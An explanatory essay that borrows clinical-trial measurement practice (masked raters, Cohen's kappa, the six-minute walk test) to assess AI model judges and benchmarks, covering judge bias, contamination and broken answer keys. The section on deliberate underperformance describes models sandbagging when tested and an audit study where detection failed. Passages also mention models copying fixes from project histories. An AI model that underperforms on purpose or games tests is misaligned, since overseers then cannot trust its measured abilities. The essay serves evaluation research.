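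Evaluators often ask AI graders for a global assessment by showing them two answers and asking which is better. One grader may choose the longer answer because it is thorough, and another may choose the shorter one because it is clear, though both have followed the instructions. Asking about accuracy, completeness and tone separately helps, just as it helps to split a double-barrelled interview question.

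Some counts, such as the number of blood transfusions, depend on a judgement that the count doesn't record. Whether a patient is admitted to hospital may depend on how many beds are free, and the maintainers of a software project may reject an agent's good code because they have no time to review it.

### Safeguards for people and for models

The FDA recommends several safeguards for clinicians' ratings. The table suggests what each could become in an AI evaluation.

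| Safeguard in a drug trial | Human graders | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Manual with standard instructions | A written guide with borderline examples | A fixed prompt containing the same guide and examples |
| Training and certification | Practice on transcripts with agreed labels, a pass mark and refresher sessions | The same pass mark on labelled transcripts, with a new test after any change to the model or prompt |
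| Reliability tested before the main study | Two graders score the same sample, and each rescores part of it later | Repeated runs, reworded prompts and both orders of any pair |
| Masked raters | Remove model names, versions and dates | Do the same, and choose a judge unrelated to the models it grades |
| Adjudication | Another expert settles disagreements | A human expert settles disagreements between judges |

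Where feasible, clinicians who rate patients in a trial should be masked to the study visit as well as the treatment. A clinician who knows it is a patient's final visit may expect improvement, just as a grader who knows which model is newest may expect it to give the best answers.

The FDA also wants sponsors to test a scale in the form they will use. Evidence that dermatologists can grade a rash from photographs doesn't show that they will grade it the same way in person. A model judge that works well on short answers likewise needs a new test before it grades transcripts with hundreds of steps.

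Fatigue doesn't affect a model judge, but small changes to its instructions can greatly alter its standards. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of three commercial scribes in which the judge confirmed 9.3% of the suspected errors under one instruction and 79.0% under another, with nothing else changed. The developer may also update the underlying model without changing the product's name. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore want evaluators to fix the model version, prompts, examples and settings before testing the judge, and to treat any update as a new judge.

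### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two experts read 100 transcripts and flag those in which an agent misled its user.

| | Second expert flags | Second expert doesn't flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert flags | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| First expert doesn't flag | 5 | 75 | 80 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

They agree on 85 transcripts. But both experts pass most transcripts, so they would often agree even if they flagged at random. If the first expert flags 20% and the second independently flags 15%, they will both flag 3% (0.20 × 0.15) and both pass 68% (0.80 × 0.85), so they will agree on 71% by chance.

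Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

κ = (0.85 − 0.71) ÷ (1 − 0.71) ≈ 0.48

Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. The experts' agreement was just under halfway from chance to perfect. They agreed on only 10 of the 25 transcripts that at least one of them flagged.

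*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 model judges with human labels. On MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons between pairs of answers, a judge that agreed with the human experts 85% of the time had a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of about 0.48. Chance agreement would have to be 71% to explain the whole gap, but it should be much lower because the human verdicts were split fairly evenly between the first answer, the second answer and a tie. Ties probably explain the rest of the gap, since the agreement figure leaves out comparisons that the human called a tie and the kappa seems to include them.

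Model judges' results also depend on the test. On MT-Bench, which measures whether a judge picks the answer people prefer, all 21 judges had kappas between 0.38 and 0.51. On JudgeBench, which measures whether a judge picks the correct answer, the kappas ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, so its good result on preferences did not indicate whether it could check mathematics.

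A good overall agreement figure can hide the errors that matter most. Abou Mrad and colleagues construct an example with 100 medical notes, five of them unsafe. One judge passes every note, and another catches all five unsafe notes but also flags five safe ones. Both agree with clinicians on 95 notes. Kappa is 0 for the first judge and 0.64 for the second, but it gives a missed unsafe note the same weight as a false alarm, so readers need the count of each kind of error. In a real evaluation of a system that advises paediatricians, model judges agreed with physicians on a graded safety scale. When the prompt asked for a pass or fail, the judges passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.

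### When senior clinicians disagree

Comparing a model judge with experts assumes that the experts agree with one another. Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses*. Six senior diabetes clinicians in the UK and a chatbot built on GPT-5.1 answered the same patients' questions about 12 cases, each with a trace from a continuous glucose monitor. Three clinicians then rated each of the 288 answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, without knowing who had written it.

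The intraclass correlation for a single rater was 0.27 for overall quality. It was highest for empathy and for how actionable the advice was (0.32 each), and lowest for clinical accuracy (0.09). This is surprising, since accuracy seems more factual than empathy. Part of the reason may be that most answers scored well on accuracy, which left little variation for the raters to agree about.

Averaging several raters' scores makes them more reliable. If one rater's reliability is *r*, the reliability of the average of *k* raters is

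*kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With three raters, this gives 0.53 for overall quality and 0.22 for accuracy. To reach 0.8, Guo and colleagues would have needed about 11 raters for overall quality and 42 for accuracy. An evaluator who can't afford 42 diabetes specialists would do better to replace the general question about accuracy with several narrower ones.

When experts agree this poorly, a model judge can't agree closely with all of them. Its agreement with one expert means little unless the evaluator also knows how well the experts agree with each other. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that several clinicians first grade the same cases using the judge's instructions, without seeing the judge's scores or one another's. The researchers also distinguish errors from legitimate differences of opinion. Evaluators should settle any disagreement about whether a note includes the instruction to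 seek emergency care, since that is a matter of fact. Clinicians can reasonably differ on whether a note is complete enough, so evaluators should report the range of opinion and where the judge falls within it.

### Whether masking changes ratings

The diabetes clinicians gave the chatbot's answers an average of 4.37 out of 5 and their colleagues' answers 3.58. Nobody told them who wrote each answer, but when they made a definite guess they were right 87.5% of the time. Length alone was a strong clue, since the chatbot's answers averaged 211 words and the clinicians' 73.

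Raters agreed less within each group of answers (0.15 for the chatbot's and 0.05 for the clinicians') than across all answers. Much of their overall agreement therefore came from the difference between the two sources. The chatbot's answers may have been better, or the raters may have reacted similarly to a recognisable style, but the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

Studies of drug trials reach different conclusions about how much masking matters. In 2012, Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues reviewed 21 trials with yes-or-no outcomes in which masked and unmasked assessors had judged the same patients. Unmasked assessors exaggerated the odds ratio, a measure of the treatment's effect, by 36% on average. A 2013 review of outcomes on measurement scales put the exaggeration at 68%. In the first review, the two sets of assessors agreed on most patients and the bias came from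 misclassifying only a few, so high agreement between raters doesn't rule out bias.

MetaBLIND, a 2020 study by Helene Moustgaard, Hróbjartsson and others, instead compared masked and unmasked trials of similar treatments, using 142 meta-analyses that covered 1,153 trials. For outcomes that depended on an assessor's judgement, unmasked trials did not report larger effects on average. The ratio of odds ratios was 1.01 (95% credible interval 0.86 to 1.19), where a value below 1 would mean that unmasked trials exaggerated the benefit.

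Comparing masked and unmasked assessors within a trial keeps the patients and treatment the same, so it isolates the effect of masking much better than comparing separate trials. But few trials use both kinds of assessor, and the investigators in those that do may have already expected bias. MetaBLIND covers a broader range of trials, but many other differences between masked and unmasked trials can hide an effect, and published reports may describe the masking wrongly. Its interval includes an average exaggeration of 14% but not 36%. An average near zero could also occur if the biases of raters who favoured the new treatment and raters who were sceptical of it cancelled out.

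Most plausibly, unmasked raters can cause serious bias when the outcome leaves room for judgement and they expect a particular result, but many trials don't meet both conditions. AI evaluators can check for this bias in their own material by giving graders the same transcripts with and without the model's name. Removing the names takes almost no effort, so it is worth doing even if the average benefit is small.

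### Biases of model judges

Names can influence model judges too. *BiasScope* (2026) lists a bias in which a judge rates identical text differently depending on whether the text carries a well-known model's name or an anonymous label. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) finds that labelling an answer as the judge's own or as another model's can bias the verdict.

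Removing the labels may not be enough, because a judge can favour its own answers without them. This self-preference is hard to measure, since a model that ranks its own answers highly may simply write good answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical evaluation, therefore compares rankings of the same answer. It takes the average rank from outside judges and the rank from the model that wrote the answer, after subtracting the effect of the answer's position. If outside judges rank an answer third on average and its own model ranks it first, the bias is two places. This method can detect self-preference even in a model that writes poor answers, and it doesn't count a high self-ranking as bias when outside judges agree with it.

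Choosing a judge from another developer only partly helps. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) notes that judges can also favour particular model families, and Abou Mrad and colleagues report that judges from different families may share errors. In the paediatric evaluation, the judges agreed with one another more than with the physicians, and a panel of models did no better than the best single judge.

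Position bias is easier to detect, because an evaluator can show the judge the same two answers in both orders. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of model judges in several languages, found that judges favoured the first answer on every criterion and in every language. When judging relevance, they chose the first answer in both orders in 17.9% of comparisons, and the second answer in both orders in 2.9%. The bias was about three times as strong in English as in Hindi.

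Position bias also varies greatly between models. Norman and colleagues found almost none in Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Qwen 3 8B chose one position about 69% of the time. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two most biased judges, also had test-retest reliability above 0.95, so an evaluator who only repeated the same comparisons in the same order would have thought them excellent. Evaluators can remove most of this bias by running every comparison in both orders and counting a win only when the verdict stays the same.

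Studies disagree on whether model judges favour longer answers. Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 between the verdict and the difference in length for all 21 judges. *PRIMEAPE* compared judges with people and found that GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers by 11.3 points more than people did, and Llama 3.3 70B by 9.9. Both studies included these two models, so the disagreement must come from the test material, the prompts or the way of measuring. *PRIMEAPE*'s comparison is more informative because a longer answer sometimes deserves to win. Weak judges don't explain its result, since leaving out the three judges with the lowest validity raised the average bias from 4.7 to 6.5 points.

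Omissions may be a more serious problem for safety. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a test that used medical notes with a fact removed. Across eight designs, model judges could tell the altered notes from the originals only slightly better than chance, although they detected added or changed facts well. Telling the judges to check for completeness didn't solve the problem. They did somewhat better when the procedure checked whether each fact from the appointment appeared in the note. To find out whether an agent's summary omits a failure, an evaluator should therefore list the failures in the log and ask the judge whether the summary mentions each one.

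### Correcting a measured rate

An imperfect judge can give a good estimate of how common a problem is if the evaluator knows how often the judge makes each kind of error. Sensitivity is the share of bad transcripts that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable transcripts that it passes.

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85 reads 1,000 transcripts, of which 120 are bad, it flags 108 of the bad ones (90%) and 132 of the 880 acceptable ones (15%). The observed rate of bad transcripts is therefore 24%, twice the true rate of 12%, and more than half of the flags are false alarms.

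Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test:

corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

(0.24 + 0.85 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.09 ÷ 0.75 = 0.12

With these error rates, the raw figure overstates any true rate below 60% and understates any true rate above it. A judge can therefore make a rare problem look common and make the difference between a good model and a bad one look smaller than it is.

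To estimate the error rates, the evaluator needs a calibration set, a sample of transcripts labelled by both experts and the judge. Suppose the set contains 100 bad and 100 acceptable transcripts. Lee and colleagues' formula then gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 20% around the corrected 12%, even if the judge reads a million transcripts. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the specificity, because most transcripts are acceptable. Lee and colleagues suggest running a small pilot and then choosing the mix of labels that narrows the interval most. In this example, labelling 180 acceptable and 20 bad transcripts instead would narrow it to about 5.5% to 18.5%.

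The correction rests on three assumptions:

- The experts' labels are right. A mistake in them has the same effect as a wrong answer key in an exam.
- The judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on the new transcripts as on the calibration set. The proportion of bad transcripts can change, but the judge's error rate on each kind can't.
- Sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1, so that the judge does better than chance.

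The second assumption is the most likely to fail. If the judge's specificity on the new transcripts is really 0.80, an observed rate of 24% implies a true rate of 5.7%, less than half the corrected figure. This could easily happen if the calibration set contains short conversations and the new transcripts are long. Sometimes the corrected rate is impossible, which means that either the sample is too small or the specificity is wrong. With a specificity of 0.85, for example, the judge should flag at least 15% of transcripts even if none are bad, so an observed rate of 10% gives a corrected rate of −7%. When sensitivity and specificity add up to only slightly more than 1, the formula divides by a number close to zero, so small errors in the inputs cause large errors in the corrected rate.

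Comparisons between two models can also go wrong when the judge's accuracy differs between them. Suppose that both mislead users in 12% of transcripts, but the second writes in a style that makes the judge wrongly flag more transcripts, which lowers its specificity for that model to 0.80. The judge flags 24% of the first model's transcripts and 28.4% of the second's. An evaluator who corrects both with the first model's error rates gets 12% and about 18%, and wrongly concludes that the second model is worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises evaluators to justify using the same calibration for several models, and to report whether the judge's accuracy differs between them. It adds that when two models are nearly tied, even a small remaining bias can put the wrong one ahead.

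### AI as an independent or supporting reader

Evaluators can also use an AI rater without letting its scores into the result. Chen, Ohlssen and colleagues (2025), in *The Framework That Survives Bad Models*, tested this on spinal X-rays from two trials of secukinumab, a drug for an inflammatory disease of the spine. Normally, two radiologists score every patient's X-rays and an arbitrator settles large disagreements. The researchers, who work for Novartis, simulated two alternatives with an image-reading model:

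- As an independent reader, the AI replaced the second radiologist and its score counted towards the result.
- As a supporting reader, the AI was only a check on the first radiologist. A disagreement between them brought in a second radiologist, and the AI's own score never counted.

The AI was only moderately accurate. As an independent reader, it biased scores slightly upward in the first trial, which had supplied its training data, and much more in the second, where patients had much milder disease. In the second trial, the treatment group's average starting score was 0.74 originally, 1.18 with the AI as an independent reader, and 0.73 with the AI as a supporting reader. Using the AI as a supporting reader also saved work, because only about 60% of patients in the first trial needed a second radiologist.

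The researchers then replaced the AI with a program that gave random scores. When the program was an independent reader, the average score in the first trial nearly doubled, from about 10 to 18.9. When it was a supporting reader, the estimates stayed close to the radiologists' own, so a bad program in this role does little harm to the result. But it disagreed with the radiologists so often that it saved no work, which means the money spent on such a program is wasted.

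However, neither trial had found a significant difference between drug and placebo on these scores. The study therefore shows that the supporting arrangement did not create a false effect, but can't show that it would preserve a real one.

A second expert could review the transcripts on which a model judge and the first expert disagree. The first expert should read each transcript before seeing the judge's verdict, because a wrong verdict could sway them. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a mammography study in which incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists. The first expert and the judge can make the same mistake, so experts should also review a random sample of the transcripts on which the two agree.

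### What to report about a judge

*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard way to document model judges. Its 45 questions fall under five headings: the context, the evaluation criteria, the prototyping stage, the final set-up and the evaluation of the judge. Some cover technical details, such as the model's version and the full prompt. Others cover what the criteria miss, whose values they reflect, and what harm a wrong result could do.

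Two of their recommendations closely resemble the FDA's. One is to pilot the criteria on a small sample that includes difficult cases, and to revise them before paying for the full evaluation. The other is to revalidate a judge in each new context. Chehbouni and colleagues observe that people often treat a judge as valid because an earlier study validated it, even if that study used a different task.

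Abou Mrad and colleagues make a more demanding proposal for medicine. As well as a description of the judge, they want evidence of how well it performs, including:

- a full table of the judge's verdicts against the clinicians' for each yes-or-no criterion
- sensitivity, specificity and an agreement coefficient, with confidence intervals and thresholds set in advance
- separate results for cases on which clinicians agreed and cases on which they split
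- random checks of cases that the judge did not flag, by reviewers who can't see its verdict.

Current practice falls well short of this. In a review of 49 healthcare studies that used model judges, 13 studies had no validation by human experts, and the rest used a median of three experts. If those experts agreed with each other no more than the diabetes clinicians did, the average of three ratings would have a reliability of only about 0.5.

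Both sets of recommendations draw mainly on existing research rather than on trials of the reports. Abou Mrad and colleagues acknowledge that the feasibility and benefits of their proposals still need testing. Answering 45 questions is a lot of work for a quick internal comparison, so evaluators will probably have to report more or less detail depending on how important the evaluation is.

A good report on a judge is also not enough when a team uses the judge's scores to improve a system. If the judge overlooks missing emergency instructions, a team that keeps the highest-scoring prompt may end up with a scribe that omits them more often, even as its scores rise. In one study that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, a new prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 points when scored by one judge, but by 13.1 points when scored by a judge from another model family. The same prompt reduced correct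 diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model.

They recommend comparing the changed system with the old one on cases not used in its development. The assessors should be independent of the team that chose the change, and should not see the judge's scores or know which system produced each output. For high-risk uses that call for open-ended clinical judgement, a system trained on a judge's scores should remain investigational until an independent study supports its intended use.

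## Performance on standardised tasks

In the six-minute walk test, a patient walks up and down a flat corridor, usually 30 metres long, and a member of staff records the distance covered. The patient may slow down or rest, but the timer keeps running.

The FDA sees several advantages in performance outcomes (PerfOs) like this one. Patients don't have to remember anything. The test conditions are the same all year, whereas a patient's answers about the past week may reflect a heatwave that kept them indoors. A well-designed task also depends less on language and culture than a questionnaire does, which helps in international trials. Most people also find a change in metres easier to understand than a four-point change on a questionnaire.

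AI benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, share most of these advantages. Every model can take the same test under the same conditions, and nobody has to recall how it did. But the results are harder to interpret than they look because, unlike a metre, which is the same length in every trial, a percentage point has a meaning that depends on which tasks the set contains.

### Practice effects and contamination

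Patients usually walk further the second time they take the six-minute walk test, because they know the course and how to pace themselves. The European Respiratory Society and the American Thoracic Society, in their 2014 standard for the test, put the average gain at 26 metres for people with chronic lung disease and the smallest difference that matters to patients at about 30 metres. Practice alone can therefore look almost like a successful treatment. The societies recommend having patients take the test twice and recording the better result. The FDA suggests letting all patients practise before randomisation and leaving more time between tests.

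In a randomised trial, both groups get the same practice, so its effect largely cancels out. Contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data, does not cancel out in this way when evaluators compare an old AI model with a new one. It is often worse for newer models, because a benchmark spreads across the web as people discuss it. Evaluators can then mistake the effect of exposure to the test for an improvement in ability.

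SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of a real bug and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to write a fix that passes tests it can't see. The projects and the original fixes are public, so models may have seen them in training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 questioned three models for 15 turns per task to find out what they remembered. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

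OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the task description did not explicitly specify. The model's written reasoning mentioned that the project had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

Evaluators can look for contamination by withholding some answers from the developer. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of original mathematics problems, and has the solutions to many of them. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 whose solutions OpenAI had, and 42% of the others. In Tier 4, the hardest, it solved 25% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had, and 55% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant, but Tier 4 had only 48 private problems, so the Tier 4 comparison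 could easily have missed a real effect.

Testing a model on new items is another way to check for contamination. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but 39% on a version built from flaws from the previous three months. Contamination may explain part of the gap. However, OpenAI warns that some of the 20 newer flaws may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules, and the two sets may also differ in difficulty for other reasons.

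Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, collected 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physicists. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. Astra got 98% right with web access and 92% without it. The small drop suggests that the model had memorised much of the literature, as a good physicist has. That is different from having seen the answers, but some contributors had used AI tools while solving their own problems, so Chandra and colleagues can't rule out that a few answers leaked.

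### Faulty answer keys

A stopwatch rarely gives the wrong time, but benchmarks often mark good answers wrong.

| Benchmark | What reviewers examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because the model o3 did not solve them consistently | Serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 public tasks, with a close review of 286 | About 30% of the 731 broken |
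| FrontierMath | The full set of 350 problems | Errors in 42% |

The tests for one SWE-bench Verified task require a function called "get_annotation". The task description never mentions that name, so a correct fix that uses a different one fails. If a model could not fairly pass any of the 82 faulty tasks (59.4% of the 138 reviewed), the highest honest score on the 500-task benchmark would be 83.6%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, which left little room to show progress. A score well above 84% would have been a reason to suspect contamination.

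OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, and scores on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The company withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. AI agents and a researcher had found 27.4% of the tasks broken, and software engineers had found 34.1% broken in a separate review. The forum post *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* describes another audit, which estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

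If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed every sound task and no broken one would score 70%. A model that scores 80.3% must therefore have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. It may have guessed what the tests required, remembered the fix, or passed tests that accepted incomplete work. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

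Models can also help find such faults. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12 the following month.

Rechecking only the answers marked wrong can introduce bias, because it can raise a model's score but never lower it. Evaluators should also recheck a random sample of the answers marked right, to find wrong answers that were credited by mistake.

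### Effort and motivation

The distance a patient walks depends partly on how hard they try. In 1984, Gordon Guyatt and colleagues randomly assigned patients with chronic heart or lung disease to walk with or without encouragement. Encouragement increased the distance by about as much as treatments had in other studies. Staff now encourage patients with standard phrases at set times. Duong, Krosschell and colleagues favour physical therapists as evaluators partly because therapists are skilled at motivating patients to attempt difficult movements (*Consensus Guidelines for Improving Quality of Assessment and Training for Neuromuscular Diseases*, 2021).

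Effort became a point of dispute when the FDA reviewed eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that weakens boys' muscles until they can no longer walk. The main trial had only 12 boys, and all received the drug after a 24-week phase with a placebo group. The drug's manufacturer, Sarepta, therefore compared their later walking distances with records of 13 untreated boys from earlier studies. After three years, the treated boys walked 151 metres farther than the untreated boys.

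The company had compared the treated boys with untreated boys of similar age, mutation and steroid use. The FDA's reviewers objected that the six-minute walk depends on motivation and encouragement, and that boys who knew they were getting a promising drug might try harder than untreated boys. Matching on age and mutation can't remove that difference. A gap of 151 metres is far larger than encouragement usually produces, but with so few boys, other differences between the groups could have contributed. The FDA approved the drug in 2016 because it slightly increased dystrophin, the muscle protein these patients lack, and required a further trial to confirm a clinical benefit.

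High and low scores support different conclusions. A patient who walks 400 metres was able to walk that far that day, but one who walks 250 might be weak, tired, discouraged or confused about the instructions. Similarly, a high score shows that a model can do the tested task under the tested conditions, if the answers haven't leaked and the scoring is sound. A low score shows only that the model didn't do the task, so an evaluator who wants to conclude that it can't needs evidence of full effort and good elicitation, meaning prompts, tools and settings that bring out the model's best work. This evidence matters most in tests of dangerous abilities, where a low score is reassuring.

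### Deliberate underperformance

A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It might do so because its instructions imply that a high score will lead to restrictions, or because someone trained it to. A model that can recognise tests could underperform only while being tested.

To check whether a patient is faking memory loss, psychologists can show them some pictures, then show pairs of pictures and ask which one in each pair they saw before. Someone with no memory of the pictures would get about half right by guessing. With 50 pairs, the chance of getting 15 or fewer right by guessing is about 0.3%, so a patient who scores that low probably knows the answers and is avoiding them. Evaluators can apply the same check to a model's multiple-choice answers. They can also check whether the model fails easy questions while solving harder ones of the same kind,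 or whether its score changes when the instructions change the consequences of doing well.

These checks catch clumsy sandbagging. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested a more careful kind in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team tried to identify which ones did but could not do so reliably. Methods based only on the models' answers failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Methods based on internal activity seemed more promising but were also unreliable.

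Further training worked better, and a single correct demonstration of the task was enough to restore the sandbagging models' full performance. The same training sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score doesn't prove that a model was holding back. This matters less in a safety evaluation, because the higher score is the better estimate of what the model can do, whatever the reason for the lower one. The main limitation is that researchers had trained these models to underperform, and a model that learned to do so on its own might respond differently.

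### Scaffolds as assistive devices

The FDA wants trials to standardise the use of walking sticks and other assistive devices, and to record which device each patient used. For a model, the nearest equivalent is the scaffold, meaning the tools, prompts and control software around it during a task.

Scaffolds can change scores more than a new model does. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that players have to work out without instructions. Its organisers chose a simple scaffold so that they could compare models fairly. The scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and, once the record grew too long, deleted its oldest parts. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and summarising old material instead of deleting it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

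OpenAI stood to benefit from the higher figure, but the organisers later found an even larger difference. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's scores on a semi-private set of games, with the simple scaffold and with one that uses OpenAI's memory features.

| Reasoning setting | Standard scaffold | Scaffold with the provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
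| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The score depended heavily on the reasoning setting with the standard scaffold, but hardly at all with the other. An evaluator who had used only the standard scaffold might have concluded that Astra needs a lot of reasoning to play these games, when better memory would have helped much more.

Both scores are legitimate, but they measure different things. A walking test without sticks measures how well patients' legs work, while a test with sticks measures how well they get about. ARC Prize now reports both results and labels each one. To predict how a model will perform in a product, an evaluator should use the product's scaffold. Using the same scaffold for every model is better for isolating what the model contributes, though that scaffold may suit some models more than others.

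Results from different scaffolds shouldn't go on one trend line without a warning. The forum post *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* notes that o3-mini scored 32% on that benchmark in OpenAI's evaluation but 11% with Epoch AI's scaffold. Tools can also let a system solve particular problems that it otherwise couldn't. Epoch AI's older analysis, *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, found that the only system with web search solved 14 problems that no other system had solved.

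### Answer formats and test equipment

A test can also measure an ability it was not meant to measure. The FDA's example is a memory test that requires fine motor skills. A patient with a good memory but stiff fingers would score badly on it. In FrontierMath, the model has to submit its answer as a Python function that takes no inputs, contains no comments and runs within 30 seconds. Leading models do this easily, but a weaker model could solve a problem and still lose the point for breaking one of these rules.

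Chandra and colleagues asked for numerical answers because physicists can write the same formula in many ways, and a model judge might fail to recognise a correct one. They specified a value for each quantity so that a program could compare the results. This created a smaller problem, because two questions did not fully specify their conventions and the researchers had to accept more than one answer.

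A few very easy items can show whether a test's format is causing a model to fail. *Spatial-IQ* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, first tried its questions on a single object, two stacked objects and a cube made of eight blocks, and attributed any failure on these to the prompt. That is a sensible first assumption, but it could hide a real weakness if a model is unreliable on easy questions.

Equipment can affect results too. Some clinics have no suitable flight of stairs for a climbing test, and a short corridor makes patients turn more often. In coding tests, the same fix may pass on Linux and fail on Windows. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* uses only the 484 tasks, out of 500, that the group has validated on its own computers. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* documents the hardware used and first reproduces OpenAI's published figures for GPT-5.4.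 Reproducing a known result is an easy way to find faults in a set-up, although it can't reveal a fault that both set-ups share.

### Unfinished tests and refusals

When a patient doesn't finish a test, the FDA wants the sponsor to record why and include the reason in the analysis. This lets the analysis distinguish a patient who stopped because of chest pain from one who left because their taxi had arrived.

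AI evaluators often give a model zero whether it fails a task or reaches a limit before finishing. FrontierMath cuts a model off after a million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) and counts a missing answer as wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% on the newer ExploitBench flaws under a limit of 300 turns, and 11.5% at similar settings when it ran into fewer limits. A limit is reasonable if users face it too, but OpenAI points out that the 300-turn limit doesn't apply to its customers.

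Refusals are harder to score. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 biology questions and gets 36 of the other 40 right. Its score is 36% if refusals count as failures and 90% if they are excluded. The lower figure measures how often the model will help a biologist. The higher figure is a better estimate of what the model knows, but it may be too high if the model refused the hardest questions. Evaluators should report the number of refusals alongside either score.

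OpenAI left Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 out of three biology and chemistry comparisons because they refused most of the questions. On a medical benchmark, it let Claude Opus 5 answer when Fable 5.1 refused, so the score reflects both models. In tests of dangerous abilities, a refusal is evidence of how the safeguards work but provides very little information about the ability. OpenAI therefore tested Astra's hacking skills without its production safeguards.

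### Saturation and consistency

Tier 4 of the corrected FrontierMath has 43 problems, two of them public. Astra scored 97.6% on the private ones, solving 40 of 41, and OpenAI declared the tier saturated. OpenAI's access to the problems is unlikely to explain such a high score. Epoch AI had withheld 20 Tier 4 problems from the company before the correction and removed seven from the whole tier, so at least 13 of the withheld problems should remain, and Astra missed at most one of them.

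A saturated test can still show that a model has reached a standard, but it can't rank the models that have. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that a benchmark's power to separate leading models comes mostly from its small share of hard items. Once several models solve those too, a one-problem difference in their scores may be due to luck or a remaining error in the answer key.

Harder problems can restore the differences between models' scores. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one on a budget of $300 in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Astra solved two conjectures, a score of 3%. No answers existed for it to memorise, and Lean can check a proof without an answer key. But a test this hard can't separate weaker models, because most of them will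 score zero.

A high average may also hide unreliability. Kelly and colleagues (2026) built *Humanity's First Exam* from 544 questions that are easy for people, starting from questions that some model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When the researchers required correct answers on repeated tries and on close variants of the same question, the average fell to 86%.

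A small error rate is enough to cause such a drop. If a model gets each attempt right with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, then over *k* attempts

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

chance of success every time = *p*^*k*

With *p* = 0.97 and five independent attempts, the model almost always succeeds at least once, but it succeeds all five times only 86% of the time. In practice, errors tend to cluster on particular questions, so these two rates are usually closer together. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. If the attempts had been independent, it would have solved more than 99.9% within four.

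Whether to measure best performance or reliability depends on the use. A mathematician who can check proofs by computer needs only one correct proof from many attempts, but a company that lets an agent pay invoices needs it to be right every time. Similarly, the better of two six-minute walks is a sensible measure of how far a patient can go, but a poor measure of whether they can reliably get home from the shops.

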